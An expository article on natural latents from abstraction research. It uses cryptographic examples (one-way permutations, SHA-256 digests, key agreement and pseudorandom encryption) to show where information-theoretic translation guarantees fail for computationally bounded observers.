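# Cryptographic counterexamples to natural latents for bounded observers

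## Natural latents and bounded observers

A natural latent is a variable that an observer can determine from each of several parts of the world separately, and that explains everything those parts have in common. The notion comes from research on abstraction, which studies why different minds in the same environment so often settle on the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that predict the same observations equally well but explain them with their own internal variables. The agents might be people from different cultures, a person and an AI system, or scientists working before and after a change of theory. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its variables translate into the other's. They prove that natural latents always translate, and that without further assumptions no other variables are guaranteed to.

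The proofs about natural latents concern information and ignore how much computation an observer would need. This idealisation is harmless for many purposes, but not for much of cryptography, where an encrypted message can have only one possible reading and still look like noise to anyone without the key. Such situations provide examples in which an observer with unlimited computing power finds a natural latent, while one with ordinary computing power finds none or finds a different one.

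### A loaded die and a photographed bicycle

Someone rolls a loaded die, whose bias is unknown, 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. An observer who has watched the first batch can predict the second better than a newcomer can. For example, if a quarter of the first rolls came up six, about a quarter of the later ones will too. The first batch helps only by giving information about the bias, so an observer who already knows the bias learns nothing more about the second batch from the first. Either batch alone is long enough to give a close estimate of the bias. The example comes from *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier online post on the same mathematics, where the bias is the model case of a natural latent.

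The batches must be long enough for an observer to learn the bias from each one. Two single rolls are also independent given the bias, but an observer can learn almost nothing about the bias from one roll, so it is not a natural latent between them. Wentworth and Lorell therefore group many rolls into two large observables, which also gives tighter error bounds.

Now take a photograph of a bicycle and cut it into small patches. The colour of the bicycle shows in any one of the patches, so an observer can lose nearly all of the picture and still name it. Wentworth and Lorell use the colour as an example of this one property only. Whether colour also accounts for everything two patches have in common is more doubtful, since two patches of the same photograph share the light of the day and the focus of the lens as well. (For a variable with both properties they turn to the temperature of a gas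 in equilibrium.)

### Mediation and redundancy in bits

Call the two batches of rolls the observables, X1 and X2. A latent, Λ, is a variable in an agent's model that the agent does not observe directly and uses to explain the observables. Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent given Λ:

P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ].

Λ is redundant if each observable alone settles its value, that is, if there are functions f1 and f2 such that

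Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

Real cases satisfy these equations only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. For redundancy, they use the conditional entropy H(Y | X), the average number of further bits needed to specify Y for someone who already knows X. It is 0 when X determines Y, and 1 when Y is a fair coin toss independent of X. Redundancy holds to within ε_red bits if H(Λ | X1) and H(Λ | X2) are both at most ε_red. The mediation error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it compares the true distribution of (Λ, X1, X2) with the one in which X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. For two observables, this divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X1; X2 | Λ), the average number of bits X1 adds about X2 for someone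 who already knows Λ. Mediation holds to within ε_med bits if this quantity is at most ε_med.

Many distributions have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only when the observables obey some exact constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2), and are independent given the shared value. One can construct such a distribution by choosing a value at random, putting a copy of it into each observable, and adding independent noise to each. The value is a natural latent as long as each observable still determines it. The copies don't have to be easy to read, and the cryptographic constructions rely on this.

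### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central result is Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper. If Λ mediates between the observables and another variable Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′, even if the two latents are otherwise unrelated. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives the intuition by comparing Λ to the only pipe between X1 and X2. Anything that appears at both ends must have gone through it.

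The proof is short for two observables and exact conditions. Given any value λ of Λ, the observables X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. They are also always equal, because both equal Λ′. For any value v, let p be the probability, given λ, that f1(X1) = v. Then p is also the probability that f2(X2) = v, and the probability that both equal v. By independence, the probability that both equal v is p². So p = p², and p is either 0 or 1. Exactly one value of Λ′ therefore has probability 1 given λ, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

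With errors the conclusion weakens to a bound:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell derive it with diagrams; it also follows from the ordinary rules for entropies. What Λ leaves open about Λ′ splits into what X1 would supply and what stays open even with X1:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1).

The entropy on the right is at most H(Λ′ | X1), hence at most ε_red. As for the mutual information, adding X2 to one side can only increase it, so

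I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ) + I(X1; Λ′ | Λ, X2) ≤ ε_med + H(Λ′ | X2) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

Adding the two gives the bound.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and records the median flip, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. Let Λ′ be the majority in the first batch. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The second batch almost always reveals Λ′ unless the coin is nearly fair, and the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines Λ′ to within about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines Λ′ exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound drops to 0.058 bits. A direct estimate with the normal approximation gives about 0.041 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here.

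Suppose Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents over the same observables. Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, so Λ determines Λ′. Λ′ also mediates and Λ is also redundant, so Λ′ determines Λ. Two natural latents are therefore the same variable under different labels, exactly or to within the stated number of bits. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable.

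### Translation between two agents

Theorem 2 concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of X1 and X2 with its own latent, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The theorem assumes that each latent mediates between X1 and X2 in its owner's model. It also assumes that both models give every value of (X1, X2) the same probability, which Wentworth and Lorell call Agreement on Observables. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

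One direction follows from Theorem 1. Alice's latent is f1(X1), which is also defined in Bob's model because X1 is. Bob assigns the observables the same probabilities, so f1(X1) = f2(X2) is as certain for him as it is for Alice. Alice's latent is therefore redundant in Bob's model, and Bob's latent determines it because a mediator determines every redundant variable. For the other direction, Bob can always take X1 itself as his latent, since X1 and X2 are independent given X1. Alice's guarantee must cover this choice, so her latent must be a function of X1. Bob could also take X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 as well, which makes it redundant.

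The bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume exact agreement about the observables. Relaxing that assumption takes care, because two distributions that coincide except on an event of probability one in a thousand can differ in entropy by about a thousand bits if that event involves a million random bits. An agent who can only compare predictions by testing samples is in an even weaker position, because distributions that no feasible test can distinguish may be very far apart.

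### Determined, but by whom?

The conditions and conclusions so far are all about entropies. H(Λ′ | Λ) = 0 means that some function takes each value of Λ to the right value of Λ′, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can compute that function. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* makes a similar point in a footnote, where it uses "determined" to mean that the conditional entropy is near zero, which may or may not imply any other sense of the word.

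The product of two large primes is a familiar example. It determines the primes, because no other pair of primes has that product, so the conditional entropy of the factors given the product is zero. Yet nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the primes when they have hundreds of digits. Searching through all possibilities is also impractical. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion keys a second, for example, would take about 10¹⁹ years.

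Likewise, the proof of Theorem 1 shows that, given λ, one value of Λ′ has probability 1, but it gives no method for finding that value. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only "in principle", and add that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. For some distributions, this would take more effort than any physical agent could make. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner used such a case to object to the wider theory of abstraction.

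### The cryptographic tools

Cryptographers call a computation efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the keys or seeds. The computation may use random bits. A bounded observer can run only efficient computations, so claims about bounded observers concern a family of probability distributions, one for each n, and describe what happens as n grows. An unbounded observer knows the distribution and can carry out any computation on what it sees.

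Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test outputs "yes" with almost the same probability on a sample from either. The difference between the two probabilities, called the test's advantage, must be negligible. In *Computational Two-Party Correlation* (Haitner, Nissim and colleagues, 2021), a quantity is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(n) for all sufficiently large n. The distributions need not be close in the ordinary sense.

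A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible probability of finding an input that f maps to f(x). Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that is also a bijection on the strings of length n, so f(x) determines x. Some one-way functions have a trapdoor, which is secret information that lets whoever holds it invert the function easily.

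A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random to every bounded observer. If it turns n bits into 2n bits, it can output at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ strings of that length. An unbounded observer can distinguish its output from a random string by trying every seed.

*On Separation Logic, Computational Independence, and Pseudorandomness (Extended Version)* (Dal Lago, Davoli and Kapron, 2024) starts its explanation of encryption with the one-time pad. The sender takes a random key as long as the message and flips each bit of the message where the key has a 1. The resulting ciphertext is statistically independent of the message, so even an unbounded eavesdropper learns nothing about the message from it. If the sender stretches a short key with a pseudorandom generator and uses the output as the pad, the scheme protects longer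 messages, but only against bounded eavesdroppers. In public-key encryption, the sender uses a key that everyone knows, and the receiver decrypts with a private key that works as a trapdoor. Either way, security means that an efficient observer without the secret key cannot distinguish the ciphertexts of any two messages of equal length.

Apart from the one-time pad, the security of these constructions is only conjectured. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. This is because a "yes" answer is quick to check when the question is whether f has an input that begins with given bits and produces a given output. If P equalled NP, such questions would also be quick to answer, and an attacker could use them to recover an input one bit at a time. Nobody has proved the converse,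 that one-way functions exist if P differs from NP, because P could differ from NP while every candidate function remained easy to invert on typical outputs.

The tools also rest on different assumptions. Håstad and colleagues constructed pseudorandom generators from one-way functions, so if either exists, both do. Public-key methods appear to need stronger assumptions. Impagliazzo and Rudich proved that key agreement, in which two parties settle on a secret over a public line, is impossible when their only resource is an idealised random function. Haitner and colleagues explain that results of this kind rule out any construction that treats a one-way function as a black box.

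### Redundancy and mediation for a bounded observer

The redundancy condition extends straightforwardly to bounded observers. Efficient redundancy holds if one efficient algorithm computes Λ from X1 and another computes it from X2, each with negligible probability of failure. If one-way functions exist, this condition is strictly stronger than redundancy in bits. It implies redundancy in bits by Fano's inequality. If an algorithm recovers a k-bit latent from X1 with failure probability η, then H(Λ | X1) is at most ηk plus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability η. For a 128-bit latent and a failure probability of one in a billion, this bound is less than a millionth of a bit. Low conditional entropy does not similarly guarantee that an efficient algorithm can recover the latent. For example, the product of two large primes determines its factors, but no known efficient classical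 algorithm finds them.

Mediation is harder to carry over, because there are at least two sensible ways of doing it and they can disagree.

Mediation by indistinguishability holds if no efficient test can distinguish the true distribution of (Λ, X1, X2) from a version that keeps Λ but redraws X1 and X2 independently, each from its distribution given Λ. For an unbounded tester, this is ordinary mediation with a different measure of error. By Pinsker's inequality, a mediation error of 0.01 bits limits every test, efficient or not, to an advantage of about 0.06. So ordinary mediation with negligible error implies the bounded version, and a bounded observer may accept mediators that an unbounded observer would reject.

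Encryption with a stretched key is a case of mediation by indistinguishability with an empty latent, where X1 is the message and X2 is the ciphertext. Dal Lago and colleagues point out that there are fewer keys than messages, so some ciphertexts are impossible for some messages and the two are not statistically independent. If the message is a uniformly random string of 2n bits and the key has n bits, the ciphertext leaves at most 2ⁿ possible messages, so the message and ciphertext share at least n bits of mutual information. They still look independent to a bounded observer. Cryptographers call this computational independence, which means that the joint distribution is computationally indistinguishable from a product of two separate distributions. Dal Lago and colleagues trace the notion to Yao and to later work by Fay. A theory of mediators also needs conditioning on a latent, which this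 case does not involve.

Mediation by prediction holds if an efficient predictor who has Λ predicts X2 no better after also seeing X1. One natural measure of a predictor's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. By this measure, seeing X1 reduces an unbounded predictor's average loss by exactly I(X1; X2 | Λ) bits, so this definition also reduces to the ordinary one when computation is unlimited.

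Key agreement is an example where the two versions differ. Two parties who share no secret exchange messages in public, and each ends up with one bit. Their bits almost always match, but an efficient eavesdropper who reads every message can guess the bit no better than chance. The two bits are the observables, and the transcript of the messages is the latent. Haitner and colleagues note that, for an unbounded observer, the two outputs are always independent given the transcript, because the parties started out uncorrelated and the transcript records everything that passed between them. The transcript therefore mediates exactly. The bit is redundant up to a negligible error, since each party has it. Theorem 1 therefore applies, and the transcript determines the bit, although by assumption no efficient algorithm can extract it.

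Mediation by indistinguishability holds trivially in this example. The bits are already independent given the transcript, so resampling them leaves the distribution unchanged. Mediation by prediction fails about as badly as it could. An efficient predictor guesses the second party's bit correctly half the time from the transcript alone, but nearly always when it also has the first party's bit.

Mediation by indistinguishability implies mediation by prediction if some efficient algorithm can draw a new X1 given Λ and the score is bounded and quick to compute. A predictor that has only Λ can then draw a substitute X1 and pass it to any predictor that takes the real one as input. If the substitute led to noticeably worse predictions, the score would be an efficient test that tells the real distribution from the redrawn one, contradicting indistinguishability. In key agreement, security rules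 out an efficient way to make this draw.

The closest published definition includes a feasibility requirement. Haitner and colleagues define a decorrelator as an efficient algorithm that receives the transcript of a two-party protocol and outputs two probabilities, one for each party's bit. A protocol counts as uncorrelated if no efficient test, given the transcript, can distinguish two independent coins with those probabilities from the parties' real outputs. Key agreement has no decorrelator. They also prove that every efficient protocol of this kind either is uncorrelated or can be used to build key agreement. So, at least for transcripts and single bits, a correlation that an efficient observer cannot explain from the transcript is cryptographically useful.

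They also found that one efficient simulator can stand in for the collective understanding of all efficient observers of such a protocol. This is encouraging for speaking of *the* predictions of a bounded observer, since different efficient algorithms might have made irreconcilable predictions from the same transcript. Both results have restrictions. The test's advantage is a small constant, whereas cryptographers would normally want it to be negligible, and the guarantees hold for infinitely many key lengths but not necessarily all.

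There seems to be no published standard definition for observables longer than a bit, or for latents that are not transcripts. Efficient redundancy and the two forms of bounded mediation are working definitions, and a construction that satisfies one form of mediation may well violate the other.

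## A one-way function between two observables

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's work on abstraction up to March 2023 in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). Much of their review concerns the Universality Hypothesis, the idea that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. They object that all the mathematical results are about information, and that information theory ignores how information is represented. Their extreme example is a one-way permutation f. Since f is a bijection, X and f(X) determine each other, so their mutual information equals the entropy of X, the maximum possible. In practice, f(X) doesn't help in finding X, because inverting f is computationally infeasible.

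The example bears on what "the same" abstraction means. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that when someone predicts that a person and an AI system will learn the same abstractions, the intuitive claim is that each could recognise the other's and translate them fairly easily. The hope that universality would make AI systems easier to align relies on this reading. Chan, Lang and Jenner doubt that information theory alone can state the claim, because two variables can share all their information without any feasible translation between them. They note that Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks, formulates his version of the hypothesis in terms of circuits as well as information. They think a complete theory will have to cover representation too. The existing results might mostly carry over to a version of information theory with computational limits, but they find it very plausible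 that this would take a lot of work and important revisions.

The objection is older than natural latents, which Wentworth dates to the end of 2023 in *The Plan* (2024), one of his yearly research updates. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised it with his earlier definitions in mind, but it applies equally to natural latents.

### Two labels for one variable

Let X be a uniformly random string of n bits, and let the observables be X1 = X and X2 = f(X). Take X itself as the latent. Given X, both observables are constants, and constants are independent, so X mediates without error. X1 is a copy of X, and X2 determines X because f is a bijection, so X is also redundant without error. The same argument works for f(X), and for any other variable that relabels X one-to-one. To an unbounded observer they are all the same natural latent. (Independent noise in each observable would change none of this, as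 long as X and f(X) stay legible.)

A bounded observer can get f(X) from either observable, by applying f to X1 or by copying X2. It can get X from X1, but to get X from X2 it would have to invert f. So f(X) has efficient redundancy and X doesn't. Suppose Alice explains the observables with X and Bob explains them with f(X). Alice can translate her latent into Bob's by applying f. Bob's latent determines hers, but he has no feasible way to compute it.

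The RSA function from public-key cryptography, with the modulus 3,233 (61 × 53), maps x to f(x), the remainder when x¹⁷ is divided by 3,233. Then f(65) = 2,790, and no other number below 3,233 gives 2,790. To get back to 65, Bob can try all 3,233 candidates or use the trapdoor, the exponent 2,753. Raising 2,790 to that power and taking the remainder gives 65 again. Anyone who can factor the modulus can work out the trapdoor, but with a 600-digit modulus, neither the search nor any published factoring method is feasible on an ordinary computer. If Bob has the trapdoor, he can translate as easily as Alice can. Whether the two labels are interchangeable therefore depends on who is using them as well as on the distribution.

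The example also needs X to be hard to guess. If X is one of a million telephone numbers, Bob can apply f to each one and see which result matches. A one-way function also doesn't have to hide all of its input. If g is a one-way permutation on strings half as long as x, then copying the first half of x and applying g to the second half is also a one-way permutation, but Bob can read half of Alice's latent directly from his own. Goldreich and Levin proved that some information about the input always stays hidden. If we attach a random n-bit string r to the input and copy it unchanged into the output, an efficient observer who sees f(x) and r can't do noticeably better than a coin toss at guessing whether x has an odd number of ones in the positions where r has a one.

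### The label that suits a bounded observer

Applying f a second time gives f(f(X)), which for an unbounded observer is another relabelling of the same natural latent. A bounded observer can compute f(f(X)) from X1 by applying f twice and from X2 by applying f once, so f(f(X)) has efficient redundancy.

The value f(f(X)) mediates between X1 and X2 under the indistinguishability definition, because it allows only one value of each, so redrawing them gives back the same pair. It doesn't mediate under the prediction definition, because a predictor with only f(f(X)) would have to invert f to find X2, while one that also sees X1 can just apply f to X1.

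| Latent | Efficient redundancy | Mediation by indistinguishability | Mediation by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | fails | holds | holds |
| f(X) | holds | holds | holds |
| f(f(X)) | holds | holds | fails |

Up to an efficient change of label, f(X) is the only latent that satisfies all three conditions. Suppose a latent Λ satisfies efficient redundancy and mediation by prediction. Efficient redundancy means that some efficient algorithm computes Λ from X2, which is f(X). A predictor given X1 can always get X2 right by applying f, so mediation by prediction requires that some efficient predictor given only Λ also get X2 right, except with negligible probability. There are therefore efficient algorithms from f(X) to Λ and from Λ to f(X).

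This makes the permutation a milder problem for the theory than it looks. Conditions stated in bits do not distinguish usable labels from unusable ones, so two agents can each have a natural latent and still be unable to translate between them in both directions. But the bounded agents in this example do share a natural latent, and the bounded conditions identify it.

### A document and its digest

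Computer systems often store something much like f(f(X)). SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns an input of any length into a 256-bit digest. Nobody has published a feasible way to find two inputs with the same digest, or to recover an unknown input from its digest much better than by guessing.

Two photocopies of a certificate each have their own specks and smudges, but the text is legible on both. The wording is standard except for a random 30-digit serial number, so there are 10³⁰ possible texts, or just under 2¹⁰⁰. The observables X1 and X2 are the two copies, and Λ is the SHA-256 digest of the text. Anyone can read the text off either copy and hash it, so Λ has efficient redundancy.

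The copies have only the text in common, so the text mediates between them. The digest also mediates if no two possible texts have the same digest. Suppose there are M possible texts and SHA-256 spreads them over the digests as a random function would. There are M(M − 1)/2 pairs of texts, and each pair collides with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the probability of any collision is at most about M²/2²⁵⁷. This is small as long as M is far below 2¹²⁸. For the certificates it is about 4 in 10¹⁸. If there is no collision, the digest determines the text, so it mediates exactly for an unbounded observer.

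Approximate mediation tolerates many more texts. Given the digest, the copies still share whatever the digest leaves open about the text, so the mediation error is H(text | Λ). When all M texts are equally likely, this is the average base-2 logarithm of the number of texts with the same digest. Averaged over random functions, it is at most

log₂(1 + M/2²⁵⁶).

With a 60-digit serial number, about 4 × 10⁴² pairs of texts would collide, but the error would still be below 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits because only a tiny fraction of the texts would be in one of those pairs.

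The example doesn't work for free prose. Shannon estimated the entropy of printed English at roughly one bit per letter, so a page of 3,000 characters carries about 3,000 bits. A 256-bit digest leaves more than 2,700 of those bits undetermined, so even an unbounded observer can't use it as a mediator. The example needs documents with few enough possible texts for the digest to single one out, but too many for a bounded observer to try them all. At a trillion digests a second, trying all 10³⁰ certificates would take about 32 billion years. With a 12-digit serial number, it would take one second, and the digest would be nearly as useful as the text.

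A bounded predictor that has the digest of a certificate and must predict X2 can test a few serial numbers, but it still has to spread its probability over almost all 10³⁰ of them. This adds about 100 bits to its log loss. If it sees X1 first, it can read the serial number there and predict the text of X2 with no loss, so only the specks remain unpredictable. Seeing X1 therefore reduces the predictor's loss by about 100 bits, almost as much as it would without the digest, even though I(X1; X2 | Λ) is zero.

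These figures assume that SHA-256 has no undiscovered shortcut. SHA-256 is also a single function with a fixed output length, so claims about polynomial time don't strictly apply to it. Making such claims requires a family of hash functions whose digest length grows with n.

### Opposite verdicts on mediation

The digest fails mediation by prediction by about 100 bits but perfectly satisfies mediation by indistinguishability. Only one text is possible given the digest, so both redrawn copies carry that text with fresh specks. Their distribution exactly matches the true one, so even an unbounded test would find no difference.

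The definition of indistinguishability doesn't require anyone to be able to do the redrawing. In this example, whether the digest satisfies it depends on the number of possible texts, not on how hard SHA-256 is to invert. With free prose, the digest would no longer satisfy it, because the redraw would almost always produce two different pages with the same digest, and an efficient test would only have to compare the pages. The digest would then fail both definitions.

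If a bounded natural latent needs only efficient redundancy and mediation by indistinguishability, the text of the certificate and its digest both qualify. Computing the digest from the text takes microseconds, but recovering the text from the digest is infeasible. So two natural latents in this sense needn't translate into each other. The bounded version of Theorem 1 would also be false, because the digest would be a mediator and the text would be efficiently redundant, yet no efficient algorithm would compute the text from the digest. Requiring mediation by prediction instead excludes this pair, because the digest is then not a mediator.

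Mediation by prediction is the relevant condition when an agent wants to discard data. Suppose an agent with a small memory observes X1, keeps a summary and later has to deal with X2. If the summary mediates in this sense, the agent can forget X1 without losing anything it needs for X2.

Mediation by indistinguishability is more useful to someone who has the data and wants to know whether a model leaves anything in it unexplained. If it holds, any efficient procedure that takes the latent and both observables will give practically the same results when the observables are redrawn. A statistician looking for correlations between the two copies beyond those the digest implies will not find any. This property is useful for checking data, as when someone who has a file's digest confirms that a download is the right one, even though they could not have written any of the file beforehand.

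The same divide appears in two informal arguments by Wentworth and Lorell for expecting different kinds of system to converge on natural latents. The first is that systems which predict some observables from others through a channel of limited bandwidth should tend to pass on the natural latent, because it is the smallest mediator. In the certificate example, a bounded system would have to pass on the serial number, because the digest would be useless to the receiver. The second argument is that systems whose reasoning must not depend too much on any single input should tend to track the natural latent, because it is the largest redundant variable. A digest works well for this, and storage systems use digests to recognise a file they already hold, whichever copy arrives. The serial number and the digest have the same entropy here, so a theory stated in bits gives no reason to expect the first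 kind of system to use the serial number and the second to use the digest.

### Wentworth's reply and later work

Wentworth replied under the 2023 post that he "totally" agreed with the point about representation. He wrote that representation had been his main work for the past month and would probably remain so in the near future.

The natural latents he introduced at the end of that year mainly dealt with a different gap, the handling of approximation. In *The Plan* he calls this the biggest problem with his earlier mathematics and says that natural latents basically solved it.

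The later forum post *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* moves closer to practice by giving a way to calculate a natural latent "in principle" when nobody knows it beforehand. The method redraws every observable once, each conditional on the others, and takes the redrawn observables together as the latent. For the two photocopies, redrawing X1 given X2 is easy: read the text from X2 and add fresh specks. The resulting latent contains the text in legible form, which is what a bounded observer needs. For the one-way permutation, redrawing X1 given X2 means finding X from f(X). This is the computation that Chan, Lang and Jenner had pointed to, and only an unbounded observer could do it.

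The 2025 paper does not consider the amount of computation involved, and the open problem that Wentworth and Lorell mention in its forum version also concerns information. They ask whether, whenever there is an approximate natural latent with some randomness of its own, there is also one that the observables determine. They had announced a proof but then found a fatal flaw in it.

So the question that Wentworth accepted in 2023 was still open at the end of 2025. In that year's edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) writes that natural latents reveal a lot about what information needs to pass between systems and much less about how to represent it. He lists "What representations are natural?" among the next bottlenecks. Another is how to sample the low-level details of a system efficiently given its high-level summary. He describes a physical obstacle to this, which is that sampling a small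 region first requires a realistic sample of its boundary. When the summary is a digest, there is also a cryptographic obstacle, because producing a certificate to match it means inverting the hash. He also proposes to study representation by training neural networks on data from physical systems and looking for regularities in how they store what they learn, though he considers this approach much less well understood.

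Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at the organisation ALTER, raised a related point in a later review of the 2023 post. She argues that if the theory claims all minds learn the same abstractions, it has to consider which abstractions a mind can learn with a feasible number of examples and amount of computation. She also distinguishes agreement about the world from agreement in the structure of beliefs, and thinks a theory of natural abstractions needs more than the first. Two agents may come to believe in the same world but represent their beliefs in quite different forms, as Alice and Bob do with X and f(X). Kosoy conjectures that agents have to use representations built from simple parts to learn efficiently, which might narrow the forms their beliefs can take.

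A function can be hard to learn even if it is easy to compute. A reader's comment under Wentworth's 2025 update gives the example of subset parity, the task of determining whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input positions is odd. Anyone who knows the subset can compute the answer easily. Gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting it in small steps, makes no progress from getting only part of the subset right, and according to the comment it needs a number of steps exponential in the size of the solution. Efficient redundancy requires only that an efficient algorithm for the latent exist, so a latent can satisfy it even if such a learner would never find that latent.

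## One secret encrypted under different keys

In the one-way permutation example, a bounded observer still has a natural latent if it uses f(X) as the label, but encryption can leave it with none. Suppose someone encrypts the same secret twice, with a fresh key each time, and publishes both ciphertexts. To an unbounded observer, the ciphertexts have almost everything in common, and the secret explains why. A bounded observer without the keys sees two unrelated random strings, so it finds no correlation for a latent to explain.

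### A million bits in common

Let S be a string of a million random bits. Choose two 128-bit keys, k1 and k2, independently and at random, and let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to a million. The observables are

X1 = S XOR G(k1) and X2 = S XOR G(k2),

where XOR flips each bit of S at the positions where the output of G has a 1.

S mediates exactly between X1 and X2. Given S, X1 depends only on k1 and X2 only on k2. The keys are independent of each other and of S, so I(X1; X2 | S) = 0.

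For redundancy, start with someone who knows S. All that X1 can still tell them is G(k1), so H(X1 | S) = H(G(k1)). This is 128 bits if G is injective, meaning that different keys always give different outputs. X1 is also uniformly random, because combining a uniformly random S with any independent string gives a uniformly random result. Therefore

H(S | X1) = H(S) + H(X1 | S) − H(X1) = 1,000,000 + 128 − 1,000,000 = 128.

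Seeing X1 cuts the number of possible secrets from 2^1,000,000 to 2^128, one for each key, and the same holds for X2. So S is a natural latent to within 128 bits. If some keys give the same output, G(k1) has less entropy and the error is smaller.

Anyone who knows S, k1 and k2 can compute both observables, so together the observables have at most 1,000,256 bits of entropy. Each has a million bits by itself, which gives

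I(X1; X2) ≥ 2,000,000 − 1,000,256 = 999,744.

For a typical G, the true figure is one bit higher. S cancels out of X1 XOR X2, leaving G(k1) XOR G(k2), so an unbounded observer who has both ciphertexts can search for the two keys that produce this string. Swapping the keys doesn't change the string, so the observer can't tell which key goes with which ciphertext. Two candidates for S remain, which accounts for the extra bit.

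Wentworth and Lorell state their errors in bits, without dividing by the size of the latent. By their Theorem 1, two latents that are natural to within 128 bits determine each other to within 256 bits, which is about 0.03% of S. Even X1 comes close to qualifying as a natural latent, since it trivially mediates between itself and X2, and X2 determines it to within 255 bits. S, X1 and X2 are roughly the same variable to an unbounded observer. In the theorem, 128 bits out of a million is a small approximation error, but those bits are the key, and without it a bounded observer can't use the other 999,872 bits that X1 carries about S.

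### Two strings of noise

Two substitutions show what a bounded observer sees. The first replaces G(k1) with R1, a million truly random bits. If an efficient test could detect the change, an attacker could use that test to break the generator. Given a string Y that is either an output of G or truly random, the attacker would choose S and k2 and run the test on S XOR Y and S XOR G(k2). The result would help the attacker tell which kind of string Y was. Since G is pseudorandom, no efficient test can detect the substitution with more than a negligible advantage.

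Replacing G(k2) with R2 in the same way turns the observables into S XOR R1 and S XOR R2, which are independent and uniformly random. Because there are two replacements, an efficient test can distinguish the real X1 and X2 from these random strings with at most twice the advantage it could have against G. The real X1 and X2 are therefore computationally independent.

The bounded observer therefore needs no latent. An empty latent trivially satisfies efficient redundancy, and by the argument just given it satisfies mediation by indistinguishability. It also satisfies mediation by prediction. If an efficient predictor could use X1 to save even one bit, on average, in predicting all million bits of X2, someone could turn it into a test with an advantage of about one in a million, far more than a secure generator allows.

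The bounded observer's model treats X1 and X2 as independent, but they share about 999,745 bits of information, which is the model's error measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. No feasible experiment would reveal this error. A searcher could list G(k) for every key and look for two entries whose XOR equals X1 XOR X2, which avoids trying all 2²⁵⁶ pairs of keys. But the list would have 2¹²⁸ entries, far too many to compile.

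The argument doesn't rely on S being random, so S doesn't have to be hard to guess, as the input of a one-way permutation does. S could be one of two known texts, each a million bits long, and the bounded observer still couldn't tell which. The observer can guess correctly half the time but has no feasible way to check. An unbounded observer can check by searching for a key that encrypts the guessed text to X1.

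### How long the key can be

The construction needs keys much shorter than the secret. If each pad is a million truly random bits, as in the one-time pad, X1 and X2 are truly independent, and an unbounded observer finds no more in them than a bounded one does. For a random secret of L bits and keys of m bits, the same calculation gives a redundancy error of up to m bits and at least L − 2m shared bits. This lower bound falls to zero when each key is half as long as the secret.

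In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon worked out how much an unbounded eavesdropper can learn from a ciphertext. Perfect secrecy means that seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the probability of any message. This requires every message to have some key that encrypts it to the observed ciphertext. No key can encrypt two messages to the same ciphertext, or the receiver couldn't decrypt it, so there must be at least as many keys as messages.

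With fewer keys, the eavesdropper learns something, but not necessarily the message. Shannon proved that if all letters are equally likely and independent, an eavesdropper learns nothing about an ordinary cipher's key, however much ciphertext they collect. So 2¹²⁸ candidates for the random string S remain after an observer has seen X1, and making S longer wouldn't reduce that number.

Real messages are different because most strings of letters are not readable English. Let D be the number of bits per letter that English wastes, compared with a language in which every string of letters is equally likely. (Shannon calls this the redundancy of the language, which is a different thing from the redundancy condition on latents.) Decrypting N letters with a wrong key gives more or less random letters, which pass for English with probability of about 2^(−DN). If the key has H(K) bits of entropy,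 the expected number of wrong keys that give a readable message is therefore about

2^(H(K) − DN).

This falls below one when N exceeds H(K)/D, which Shannon calls the unicity distance. Beyond it there is usually only one possible solution.

Shannon puts the redundancy D at about 0.7 decimal digits per letter, or 2.3 bits, which gives a 128-bit key a unicity distance of 128/2.3, or about 55 letters. His later estimate of one bit of entropy per letter raises D to about 3.7 and reduces the distance to about 35 letters. Even with the lower value of D, the expected number of readable wrong solutions for a page of 3,000 letters is around 2⁻⁶⁸⁰⁰. So if S is a page of English instead of random bits, the redundancy error practically disappears, because an unbounded observer can read S from either ciphertext alone, though both ciphertexts still look like noise to a bounded observer.

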